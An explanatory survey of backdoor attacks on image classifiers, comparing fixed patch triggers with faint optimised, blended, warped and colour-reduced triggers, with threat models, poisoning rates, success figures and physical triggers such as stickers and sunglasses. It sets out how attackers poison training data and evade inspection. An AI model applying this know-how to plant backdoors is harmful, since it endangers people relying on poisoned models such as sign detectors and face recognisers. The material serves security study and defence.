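# Backdoor triggers in image models: fixed patches and imperceptible optimised perturbations

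## What a backdoor trigger is and how it is measured

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the model, usually during training. The model classifies ordinary images as its owner expects, but when an image contains a particular change, called the trigger, it outputs the label the attacker chose. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, defines a backdoor more strictly, requiring that the unexpected behaviour appear if and only if the trigger is present and that the trigger send images of any class to the same target label.

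CIFAR-10, the public dataset used in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), contains colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as birds, frogs and trucks, with 5,000 training images per class. An attacker might want a classifier trained on these photographs to label pictures of anything as "bird". She stamps a black-and-white square of 3×3 pixels in the corner of a hundred or so photographs of frogs, trucks and dogs, labels them all "bird", and gets them into the training set. The trained model still classifies a photograph of a frog correctly, but if the square is stamped on that photograph, the model classifies it as "bird". *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced this method.

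### What the attacker controls

A threat model describes what an attacker can change and what she knows. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) sorts attacks by how much of the training process the attacker controls. She may train the model herself or only supply some of the data.

Gu and colleagues had a malicious trainer in mind. A user who lacks the hardware sends a description of the network and a training set to an outside firm, which returns trained weights. The user tests the model on images kept aside and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The attacker works inside the firm and can do nearly anything, such as adding images with any labels, changing the learning rate, or even writing the weights by hand. But the user fixed the architecture, so the attacker can't add a separate trigger detector, and she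 never sees the images that the user kept aside. In a variant of the attack, the user downloads a ready-made model and retrains part of it for a new task, so the backdoor has to survive the retraining.

A data supplier has much less control. The victim gathers images from many sources and runs the training, while the attacker controls only the images she contributes and perhaps their labels. Guo and colleagues allow that she may also know the architecture and the training settings. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) assume she knows less and has only examples of the target class, some loosely related public images and a general idea of the task. In one of their examples, a face recogniser is trained on photographs of many different people. A malicious contributor can alter her own pictures, but she has no access to anyone else's and may not know who else will be in the set.

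Some attackers fit neither description. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks that change the weights of a finished model, sometimes by flipping only a single bit in a device's memory.

Who can see the poisoned images depends on who controls the training. A malicious trainer hands over only the model, so the user never sees the images and they can be crude. A data supplier's poisoned images must get past whoever checks the training set. Both attackers must later present the trigger again on a live input, which someone may also be watching.

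### Two ways to write a trigger

In this section, x is the original image and x′ is the triggered image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a 32×32 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1.

A fixed patch trigger replaces pixels:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The pattern is p, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The mask m is a grid with 1 where the pattern replaces the original pixel and 0 where the image stays unchanged. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two, as in an early attack described by Guo and colleagues, which faded a pair of black-framed glasses into photographs of faces.

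An additive trigger keeps the pixels and nudges them:

x′ = clip(x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is a pattern with one small positive or negative number for each value in the image. The condition on the right is the L-infinity budget, which limits every entry of δ to between −ε and ε. The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A common budget is 16/255. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this allows a shift of at most 16 steps. The formula does not specify how δ is produced. In an optimised trigger, gradient descent on some model's loss produces it.

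A patch changes the image by m ⊙ (p − x), which depends on x, so a white square changes a dark corner a lot and a snowy one very little. The additive trigger makes the same change to every image, except where clipping limits it. For example, a pixel value of 250 can rise by at most 5, because the maximum is 255.

### How large the change is

Researchers usually measure the size of a change with one of three norms. The L1 norm adds up the absolute size of every change. The L2 norm squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root, so that large changes count for more. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change.

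A nine-pixel patch covers 27 values. If each value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the largest possible change, the patch has an L1 norm of 27, an L2 norm of √27 ≈ 5.20 and an L-infinity norm of 1. A full-image pattern that changes all 3,072 values by the full budget of 16/255 has an L1 norm of 3,072 × 16/255 ≈ 193, an L2 norm of √3,072 × 16/255 ≈ 3.48 and an L-infinity norm of 16/255 ≈ 0.063.

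Measurements of real triggers are close to the computed values. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. The table shows two of their CIFAR-10 measurements beside the computed values.

| Trigger on a 32×32 colour image | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-pixel patch at full contrast (computed) | 27 | 5.20 | 1 |
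| BadNets patch (measured) | 13.2 | 2.84 | 0.811 |
| Full-image pattern at 16/255 (computed) | 193 | 3.48 | 0.063 |
| Narcissus trigger in training images (measured) | 188 | 3.43 | 0.063 |

The measured patch has about half the L1 norm of the extreme case, as expected for a nine-pixel patch on photographs whose corners are mostly neither black nor white. The L1 norm of the Narcissus trigger is just under the computed maximum, so nearly all of the trigger's values must be at or near the limit.

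The full-contrast patch is about seven times smaller than the faint pattern by the L1 norm, but sixteen times larger by the L-infinity norm. By the L2 norm, the patch is larger only if its values change by more than about two thirds of the range, and the measured patch falls short of that. None of these norms models human eyesight, and the choice between them affects which designs a limit allows. An L-infinity limit of 16/255 excludes any patch with substantial contrast, while an L1 limit of 30 would allow the patch and exclude the full-image pattern.

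A stated budget may also cover only one stage of the attack. Zeng and colleagues limit the trigger in their poisoned training images to 16/255, then add it at three times that strength, 48/255, to the images they want the model to misclassify. They reason that live inputs get less review than training data. Tajalli and colleagues measured both versions on CIFAR-10 and found an L1 norm of 542 for the stronger one and 188 for the one in the training set.

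### Whether the attack worked

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Users check it before accepting a model, and a competent attack barely changes it. In Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network) reached 94.7% both without poisoning and with the BadNets patch on 0.3% of its training images.

Average accuracy over ten classes can hide damage to one of them. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every training image of a class, the model came to rely entirely on the trigger and misclassified images of that class without it. This lowers overall accuracy by about ten points, and milder versions of the same fault would be much harder to spot. Zeng and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the target class separately.

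The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. With f for the model, y for the true class and t for the target, it is

ASR = Pr[ f(x′) = t | y ≠ t ]

The condition after the bar excludes images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "bird", a triggered bird image classified as "bird" is not evidence that the trigger worked. Abbasi and colleagues' definition omits this condition, so a trigger that did nothing would score 10% on a perfectly accurate ten-class model. Tajalli and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for the patch at 0.3%.

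The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Some papers calculate it over the whole training set and others over the target class alone. In the running example, an attacker who alters 300 of the 5,000 bird images has poisoned 0.6% of the training set, or 6% of the target class.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the poisoned images the wrong labels, for example by labelling frogs as birds. Turner and colleagues found that about 75 such images, 0.15% of the CIFAR-10 training set, were enough to plant a backdoor. But anyone who looks at the images can see that the labels are wrong. The same researchers trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it on a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and inspected the images with the highest loss. The first 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images.

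In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct. If the target class is "bird", the attacker adds the trigger only to photographs of birds, so a person checking the labels finds no errors.

A patch is much harder to teach when the poisoned images keep their true labels. If a picture of a frog is labelled "bird", only the square in the corner predicts the label, so the model has to learn the square to get the example right. If the picture does show a bird, the model can use the bird instead. Training changes the weights most on examples the model gets wrong, so once it recognises the bird, little error is left to tie the square to the class. Zeng and colleagues tried the same patch both ways on 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The ASR was 88.12% with false labels and 2.60% with true labels. Poisoning more images with true labels helps only slowly. When Turner and colleagues patched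 a quarter of the target class, using each class as the target in turn, the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

Their remedy also tests the explanation. They altered the bird photographs slightly so that a separately trained model had trouble recognising them, then stamped the square on top. With 75 images treated this way, half of the classes passed 50%. Throughout training, the model's loss on these images stayed high whenever the researchers removed the square, so it had learned the square and hardly used the bird. However, hiding the birds under heavy random noise made the attack less effective. Turner and colleagues suggest that when the square appears only on training images with no other content, the model learns an association too weak to override a clear picture of a frog.

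Another option is to strengthen the trigger. Zeng and colleagues optimise it towards the target class and report an ASR of 97.36% with 25 correctly labelled images. Optimisation is not required, however. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes the same competition between the trigger and the natural features of the class, and reports strong clean-label attacks with a pattern computed from a formula, without a surrogate model (a stand-in that the attacker trains because she does not have the victim's). ASRs from dirty-label and clean-label attacks are not directly comparable, even at equal poisoning rates.

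### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image with a small, precomputed change that makes a model misclassify it. The attacker exploits a weakness that the model acquired in training nobody had tampered with, which is why Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs bugs in non-malicious models.

A backdoor has to be put into the model, which requires access that an adversarial attack does not need. Wang and colleagues draw this distinction and add a second, that an adversarial change works only on the image it was made for, while a trigger works on all images. The second distinction fails because universal perturbations were already known. These are single patterns that shift a model's output on most images they are added to, sometimes across different architectures. A universal perturbation and an optimised full-image trigger can both be a δ found by gradient descent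 under a budget, so it may be impossible to tell them apart from the pattern alone.

Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a backdoor trigger depends on the model having been trained on poisoned data. One way to check for this dependence is to add the pattern to images of frogs and test them on a model trained in the same way on clean data. If that model also answers "bird", poisoning doesn't fully explain the pattern's effect. An arbitrary 3×3 square should have almost no effect on a clean model, so its success is good evidence of a planted backdoor. The result is harder to predict for an optimised trigger, because the optimisation favours features that a clean model may respond to anyway, and poisoning might only strengthen the response.

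### Three positions on trigger design

Researchers disagree about what makes a good trigger. Some favour a fixed patch because it requires no computation or access to any model, and works with very few mislabelled images. Zeng and colleagues see the arbitrary choice of pattern as the flaw in earlier clean-label attacks. They propose optimising the trigger towards the target class, with an L-infinity bound to keep it faint. Tajalli and colleagues object to judging stealth by pixels alone, because a backdoor can leave a measurable trace in the image, the model's internal features or its parameters. In their measurements, attacks that left a small trace in one of these places often left a large one in another.

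## The case for fixed patch triggers

The argument for defending against fixed patches first, when time is limited, is that almost anyone could use them. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate model or knowledge of the victim's architecture. Many kinds of network learn the patch, often within a few passes over the training data. The attacker can also print the patch or wear something similar, whereas adding a faint pattern to every pixel requires access to the image file between the camera and the model.

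### Digits and stop signs

Gu and colleagues first tested the patch on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. Both were in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original image. They added a trigger to copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies false labels, and trained a standard convolutional network on the training set with these copies included.

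In one version of the attack, the trigger made the network classify one chosen digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, across all 90 pairs of digits, the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger shifted every digit up by one, so the network still had to recognise the digit. It failed on 0.56% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. Some runs converged only after the researchers adjusted the training settings, which an attacker can do only if they control the training and don't just supply data.

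MNIST is an easy case because a bright pixel in that corner never occurs by accident. The next test used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and a detector that locates each sign and classifies it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each roughly the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues pasted them digitally onto stop signs and labelled those images as speed-limit signs.

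The backdoored detectors classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. All three pictures worked without any optimisation. Average clean accuracy was 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor and 89.3% for the one with the square. The flower did not lower the average, but the bomb lowered it by 2.9 points. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the square and to 76.3% with the bomb, so a user who checked each class separately might have noticed.

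In a second attack, the square made the detector give a random wrong label to any sign. Accuracy on signs with the square fell to 1.3%. A detector without the backdoor still classified 82.0% of the same images correctly, so little of the drop came from the square covering part of the sign. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph can't establish a success rate, but it showed that a network trained on digitally added squares can respond to a paper one.

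### How a network comes to hold a patch detector

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds the results, so a filter gives a high value where the pixels match its pattern. Training starts from random filters and adjusts them to reduce the loss.

Suppose an attacker adds a square to the corner of some frog images and labels them "bird". Training could reduce the loss on these images by making the network classify all frogs as birds, but thousands of correctly labelled frogs counteract that change. Clean images don't contain the square, so they do almost nothing to counteract a filter that starts to respond to it. The small weight updates from the poisoned images therefore add up, and later layers learn to connect the filter's response to "bird".

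Gu and colleagues found filters dedicated to detecting the trigger in the first layer of their MNIST networks, but not in the first layer of their traffic sign detectors, where the patch appeared at different sizes and angles. In those detectors, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. The researchers suggest that the network builds its patch detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes.

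A backdoor can survive when someone reuses the network, because the patch detector is in the convolutional layers. In the last experiment in BadNets, a user downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs. She keeps the convolutional layers and trains new final layers on clean Swedish photographs. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network adapted from a US network without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

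The paper's abstract gives a larger figure for this experiment, an average drop of 25%. To get this drop, the attacker has to multiply the input weights of the patch-detecting neurons by 20 before she publishes the US network. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, 25 points below the honest network's accuracy on the same signs. Clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%. Without the multiplication, the backdoor survives retraining but is much weaker. In both cases, it only causes errors and doesn't determine which class the network predicts.

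Networks usually learn the patch quickly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. With the BadNets patch, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes over the training data). Five of the eight other attacks they tested were about as fast. But in some runs reported in *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, the loss on patched training images was no lower than on clean ones, although the patch worked well on test images. This is possibly because random cropping during training cut the small patch out of some images. Li and colleagues trained without random cropping.

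Vision transformers cut an image into squares, turn each square into a list of numbers called a token, and pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. Many also have a class token that collects the information for the final answer. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer's internal values for the same images with and without a trigger. They then added the average difference, which they treated as a direction, to clean images inside the model. For fixed triggers such as the BadNets patch, adding this direction to all tokens activated the backdoor from the earliest layers, while adding it to the class token alone had little effect until later layers. This suggests that the model first detects the patch where it appears and only later passes the information to the class token.

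The researchers then removed the direction from the models' weights. Across 33 models with various triggers, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A transformer may therefore detect patches, and most other triggers in the study, using little more than one direction. Finding that direction required knowing the trigger, so the procedure isn't a defence.

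### Success rates across ten attacks

The early experiments used networks that are now old. Tajalli and colleagues provide current figures for ten attacks on ResNet-18. Their datasets include CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and Imagenette (ten classes of larger photographs). The table gives the ASR in per cent, first at a higher poisoning rate and then at a lower one.

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
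|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | data | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 94.0 | 100 / 86.7 |
| Blend | faded-in picture | data | 99.8 / 94.8 | 99.7 / 88.6 | 99.4 / 84.2 | 98.9 / 73.5 |
| Adap-Patch | several patches | data | 30.1 / 92.2 | 66.7 / 3.0 | 41.6 / 0.3 | 20.2 / 0.6 |
| Adap-Blend | faded-in picture | data | 53.9 / 87.9 | 90.6 / 82.0 | 96.4 / 81.6 | 94.9 / 54.4 |
| Narcissus | optimised, true labels | data | 100 / 98.9 | 70.9 / 33.1 | 98.8 / 99.0 | 86.1 / 13.6 |
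| Grond | optimised, true labels | training | 92.9 / 76.6 | 58.7 / 43.5 | 76.3 / 74.3 | 60.2 / 1.8 |
| WaNet | warping | training | 98.5 / 95.3 | 99.8 / 91.7 | 99.9 / 87.9 | 97.2 / 61.0 |
| BppAttack | fewer colour levels | training | 99.8 / 69.5 | 99.9 / 88.0 | 98.4 / 4.7 | 73.6 / 1.0 |
| DFST | style filter | training | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 99.8 | 99.5 / 99.7 |
| DFBA | patch | finished model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

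The higher poisoning rate is 5% and the lower one is 0.3%, with two exceptions. WaNet and BppAttack need 2% instead of 0.3% on CIFAR-10. Narcissus and Grond can only poison the target class, so their higher rate is 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. DFBA changes the weights directly and uses no poisoned images.

On CIFAR-10, 0.3% is 150 images, and the patch still reaches 100%. It also works on every architecture in the study. The next table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 at the higher rate for two convolutional networks and a small vision transformer. A dash marks combinations that Tajalli and colleagues didn't test.

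| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blend | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9 | 64.6 | 83.5 |
| Narcissus | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grond | 92.9 | 85.0 | 100 |
| WaNet | 98.5 | 99.4 | 22.1 |
| BppAttack | 99.8 | 59.5 | 3.5 |
| DFST | 100 | – | – |
| DFBA | 100 | 100 | – |

Warping and colour reduction nearly fail on the transformer, but Narcissus and Grond both reach 100%, so the result doesn't favour patches over optimised triggers. The transformer was also weak, trained from scratch to a clean accuracy of about 80%, against 94.7% for ResNet-18. Karayalçin and colleagues started from pretrained transformers and got WaNet to work, though they trained for 20 epochs, while the patch needed 5. Warping seems harder for transformers to learn, but not impossible.

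Whether the patch outperforms Narcissus depends on the dataset. At 0.3% poisoning on Imagenette, the patch reaches 86.7% and Narcissus 13.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, Narcissus reaches 99.0% and the patch 94.0%.

These numbers are not a fair ranking of the attacks, and Tajalli and colleagues say that their results are not a leaderboard. Some of the patch's lead comes from the labels, because the BadNets attacker may mislabel her images and the Narcissus attacker may not. DFST beats the patch on Imagenette at the lower rate, but its attacker controls the whole training process. The adaptive attacks give up some ASR to leave a smaller trace in the model's features.

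Blend is a fairer comparison because its attacker also alters only images and labels and uses a fixed trigger. At 0.3% poisoning, the patch's ASR is 5 to 13 points higher than Blend's on all four datasets. The patch is also reliable. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 models at 5% poisoning with other random seeds, the patch's ASR varied by less than half a point, while WaNet's ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%.

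### Physical objects as triggers

A digital trigger only works if the attacker can edit the image before the model receives it. *CIS-BA* (2025), which proposes an attack on object detectors, identifies this as a weakness of digital triggers in real-world use. A physical trigger avoids the problem because the camera records it as part of the scene.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues tested physical objects as triggers in face recognition. They photographed ten volunteers with seven ordinary objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs indoors and outdoors, including 535 without any object. They labelled some of the photographs with an object as a target person, then used them to fine-tune three pretrained networks.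 Each volunteer served as the target in turn.

At a poisoning rate of 25%, every trigger object except the earrings reached an attack success rate of at least 98% on VGG16. The same six objects reached between 81% and 100% on the other two networks. On both of those networks, using the dot stickers as the trigger lowered clean accuracy to about 90%, from 99% or more without a backdoor.

The earrings had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 58% to 85%, which Wenger and colleagues traced to the earrings' position. Face recognisers rely on the middle of the face and make little use of its edges. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the ASR on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses and a bandana off the face made them less effective. An attacker can therefore use almost any object, but has to place it in the area the model relies on.

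Physical triggers needed 15% to 25% poisoning, far more than the 0.3% in Tajalli and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. But the training set for the physical triggers had only about 430 clean photographs, so a rate of 25% means roughly 140 poisoned ones, close to the 150 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 tests. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say whether the rate or the number of poisoned images matters more.

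Two further tests gave the attacker fewer resources. In the first, she controlled only ten of the 75 people in the training set and chose a target among the other 65, all public figures. Five of the six objects still reached 85% or more, while white tape fell to 68%. In the second, she had no photographs of people wearing the object, so she pasted sunglasses or a bandana onto ordinary portraits. The trained model responded to the real objects about as well as to the pasted ones. This makes the attack much easier, since she doesn't have to persuade anyone to pose.

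Like a fixed patch trigger, a bandana is visible, confined to one area and chosen by hand, though it isn't strictly a fixed patch because it covers different pixels in every photograph. Abbasi and colleagues list T-shirts, Post-it notes, flower stickers and exercise balls among the triggers used against object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a scene. The trigger in *DETOUR* (2026) is a mug. The attacker trains the detector with the mug at many sizes, positions and viewing angles, because a patch that a model has learned in one position may fail in another.

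### Visible marks and wrong labels

The obvious objection to fixed patches is that people can see them, which Tajalli and colleagues write makes poisoned images easy to spot. The wrong labels also reveal the poisoning.

Supporters of the patch can reply that often nobody looks at the images. A user who downloads a finished model never receives the poisoned ones. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained networks. For 22 of the linked model pages, they found no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a file. One well-known model had a checksum that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this, so those users weren't making even easy checks. Wenger and colleagues point out that many large technology companies rely on crowdworkers to collect and clean training data, and Karayalçin and colleagues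 cite research that treats the poisoning of web-scale image datasets as a practical concern. Live images often go straight from a camera to a model.

People may also see a trigger without finding it suspicious. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) studied triggers such as green sunglasses and a red hat, which a guard at an entrance would have little reason to question. Their method searches for the object that activates a network's backdoor. The right object was among its top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

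The reply is plausible, but none of these studies measured how often people inspect training sets or live inputs, and the answer must vary a lot between a hobby project and an airport. The reply also covers only human inspection. Software can search for labels that don't fit, and it can also exploit the ease with which networks learn a patch. Li and colleagues' training method identifies images whose loss drops suspiciously fast. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, found that a prominent patch draws nearly all of a transformer's attention heads (units that each choose which parts of the image to use) to the same spot. On one attack, their detector caught every triggered image and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean ones. The patches in their tests were optimised, so the result may not hold for a plain square.

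## How trigger design moved from visible patches to faint patterns

A BadNets patch is easy to see, so from 2017 on researchers tried to make poisoned images look normal. They faded the trigger, spread it over the whole image or replaced it with a slight distortion. Eventually they found ways to leave the trigger out of the training images.

### Blending and faint masks

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data and can add only a few images to that data. The attacker blends a second picture into the whole photograph by setting every entry of a patch trigger's mask to the same fraction, the blend ratio α.

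The ratio α caps the change in any pixel value at that fraction of the full range, so a ratio of 0.02 keeps every change within about 5/255 and a ratio of 0.2 within 51/255. The researchers tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. At 0.2, the cartoon looked like a watermark, but the noise was still hard to notice, so the limit alone doesn't determine how visible a pattern is.

The attacker can use a low ratio in the training images and a higher one on live inputs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for a face recogniser covering 1,283 people, with about 600,000 clean images available for training and testing.

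| Pattern | Ratio in training | Ratio at test | 115 poisoned images | 577 poisoned images | 1,154 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.3 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 28.0 | 44.9 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 38.5 | 85.9 | 95.6 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.7 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.4 | 100 | 100 |

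Blending made the pattern harder to see, but the poisoned images still had the wrong labels. It also requires the attacker to edit the whole live image, which Chen and colleagues admit may not be feasible. They therefore also tried glasses as a trigger, blending them faintly into training images and then having people wear them in front of the camera. With real sunglasses, the attack reached 100% ASR for two of five volunteers after the researchers added 40 poisoned images, half of them real photographs of other people wearing the glasses. For the other three, ASR stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images.

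Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, thought blended pictures were still too easy to spot. They replaced the picture with a mask of small changes in pixel intensity and compared two ways of making it. To make the static mask, which requires no model, they divided the image into small squares and added a constant, such as 10 out of 255, to the pixel at the same position in each. With 2×2 squares, this brightens a quarter of the pixels.

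The adaptive mask builds on research into universal perturbations. The attacker chooses a source class and a target class and starts with an empty mask. For each image of the source class, she checks whether the mask makes a surrogate model assign the image to the target class. If it doesn't, she uses the surrogate's gradients to estimate the smallest extra change that would move the image to the boundary between the two classes. She adds this change to the mask and clips every entry to the L-infinity budget. Optimised triggers with an L-infinity budget therefore existed four years before Narcissus, although this one was designed for images from a single source class and the poisoned images had false labels.

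On German traffic signs, both masks were limited to changes of 10/255. When the attacker had no access to the victim's training images and added 4,000 poisoned ones, the attack success rate was 22% for the static mask and 88% for the adaptive one. With access to the training images, the rates were 72% and 95%. Optimisation made little difference on easier tasks. Both masks exceeded 98% on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST a static mask with a change of 1/255 reached nearly 100% with ten poisoned images.

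Liao and colleagues compared a static mask at 10/255 with an adaptive one at 6/255, because these had similar attack success rates. Blurring the test images hardly affected the static mask but cut the adaptive mask's success rate by 34.6%. The adaptive mask was both optimised and lower in amplitude, so the experiment can't show which of these made it less robust to blurring.

### Hidden text and penalised noise

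Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, borrowed a method for hiding messages in pictures. A computer stores each pixel value as eight bits, and changing the last bit changes the value by only 1. The researchers repeated the word "Apple" 100 times, converted the text to bits and replaced the last bits of the image's pixel values with them. The text has 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the remaining 928 bits replace second-to-last bits, and no value changes by more than 3.

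Networks could learn this trigger, but they took much longer when the text was short. On CIFAR-10, a model needed 300 epochs to learn a text of 200 characters and only 11 to learn one of 600. The longer text changes more of the image, so it is slightly easier to see.

The same paper also describes an optimised trigger. It starts from the Trojaning attack, published by Liu and colleagues in 2018, in which the attacker optimises a trigger to excite particular neurons inside the model. That trigger is plainly visible. Li and colleagues added a penalty on its size. They chose the neuron in the second-to-last layer with the largest weight towards the target class, started from random noise δ₀ and adjusted the noise δ to minimise

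θ‖A(δ) − c·A(δ₀)‖₂ + λ‖δ‖ₚ

A is the neuron's activation. With c set to 10, the left-hand term is smallest when the noise activates the neuron ten times as strongly as the starting noise did. The right-hand term keeps the noise small, and θ and λ set the balance between the two terms. Because these aims conflict, the researchers focused first on activating the neuron and then on shrinking the noise. Finally, they added the noise to training images, gave those images the target label and retrained the model.

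The paper tests penalties on the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and the L0 norm, which counts the changed pixels. With the L0 penalty, which concentrates the trigger in a few pixels, the attack success rate passed 90% within a few epochs, while the L2 penalty needed more than ten. The L-infinity results are hard to interpret. The paper gives limits of 0.11 to 0.15 in one place but elsewhere reports that the optimisation gets stuck below 0.6 and demonstrates the attack with larger values. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, even 0.11 is well above the now common budget of 16/255, or 0.063.

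### Weaker patches, warps and fewer colours

Blending, masks and hidden text still relied on false labels. Turner and colleagues, who kept the labels correct by making the photographs hard to recognise, also tried to make the black-and-white patch less visible. They added 16, 32 or 64 to the pixel values where its pattern was white and subtracted the same amount where it was black, instead of replacing the pixels.

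With "dog" as the target, the weaker patches failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300. With 300, the attack success rate rose with amplitude up to 64 and stayed about the same from there to 255. Using a brighter patch on live inputs also helped here. With the pattern in all four corners, wherever the amplitude-16 patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength patch succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the same model.

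Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, argued that people easily notice foreign content in an image but are bad at spotting slight distortions of shape. Their trigger therefore bends the image instead of adding anything to it. The attacker lays a coarse grid of points over the image (4×4 in the experiments) and picks a small random shift for each point. Interpolation turns these into a smooth field of shifts across the whole image, and each pixel takes its value from a slightly displaced position. The attacker generates this field once, without optimisation, and applies it to every image. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate was 99.55%.

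A warp that is hard to see can still exceed an L-infinity budget, which limits the change to any single pixel. If a sharp edge moves slightly, a pixel beside it may change from nearly black to nearly white.

*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) exploits people's insensitivity to small differences in colour. Its trigger reduces each colour channel from 256 levels to 32 by rounding every value to the nearest remaining level. The levels are about 8 apart, so rounding alone changes a value by at most 4. Rounding can leave visible bands in smooth areas such as sky. The attack removes them by dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. As with warping, the rule is the same for every image but the pixel changes differ.

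Wang and colleagues explained to 40 people how each attack works, then asked them to sort original images of traffic signs from triggered ones. The participants misjudged 5.0% of images for patches, 4.7% for blending, 30.9% for warping and 49.4% for colour reduction. The colour reduction figure is about what they would get by guessing. In the test by Nguyen and Tran that Wang and colleagues copied, the figures were 7.4% for patches, 5.7% for blending and 28.0% for warping. Most people checking a dataset would not have been told how the attacks work, so they would probably miss more triggers.

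However, both attacks require control of the training process. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes fixed patterns as more realistic than input-dependent triggers when an insider has access only to the data.

### Faint training images with a visible trigger

Turner and colleagues still put the patch in the training images. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, left it out.

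Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify frogs with a patch as "bird". She runs a photograph of a patched frog through a pretrained network and records the image's features, which are the values in one of the network's later layers. She then uses gradient descent to change a photograph of a bird, within a small limit per pixel, until its features are close to the frog's. The photograph still shows a bird and has the correct label. When the victim trains a classifier on top of the same network, the classifier learns to label images with such features "bird", so it also labels patched frogs "bird". The attacker keeps the patch secret until she uses it, and it works at random positions on new images.

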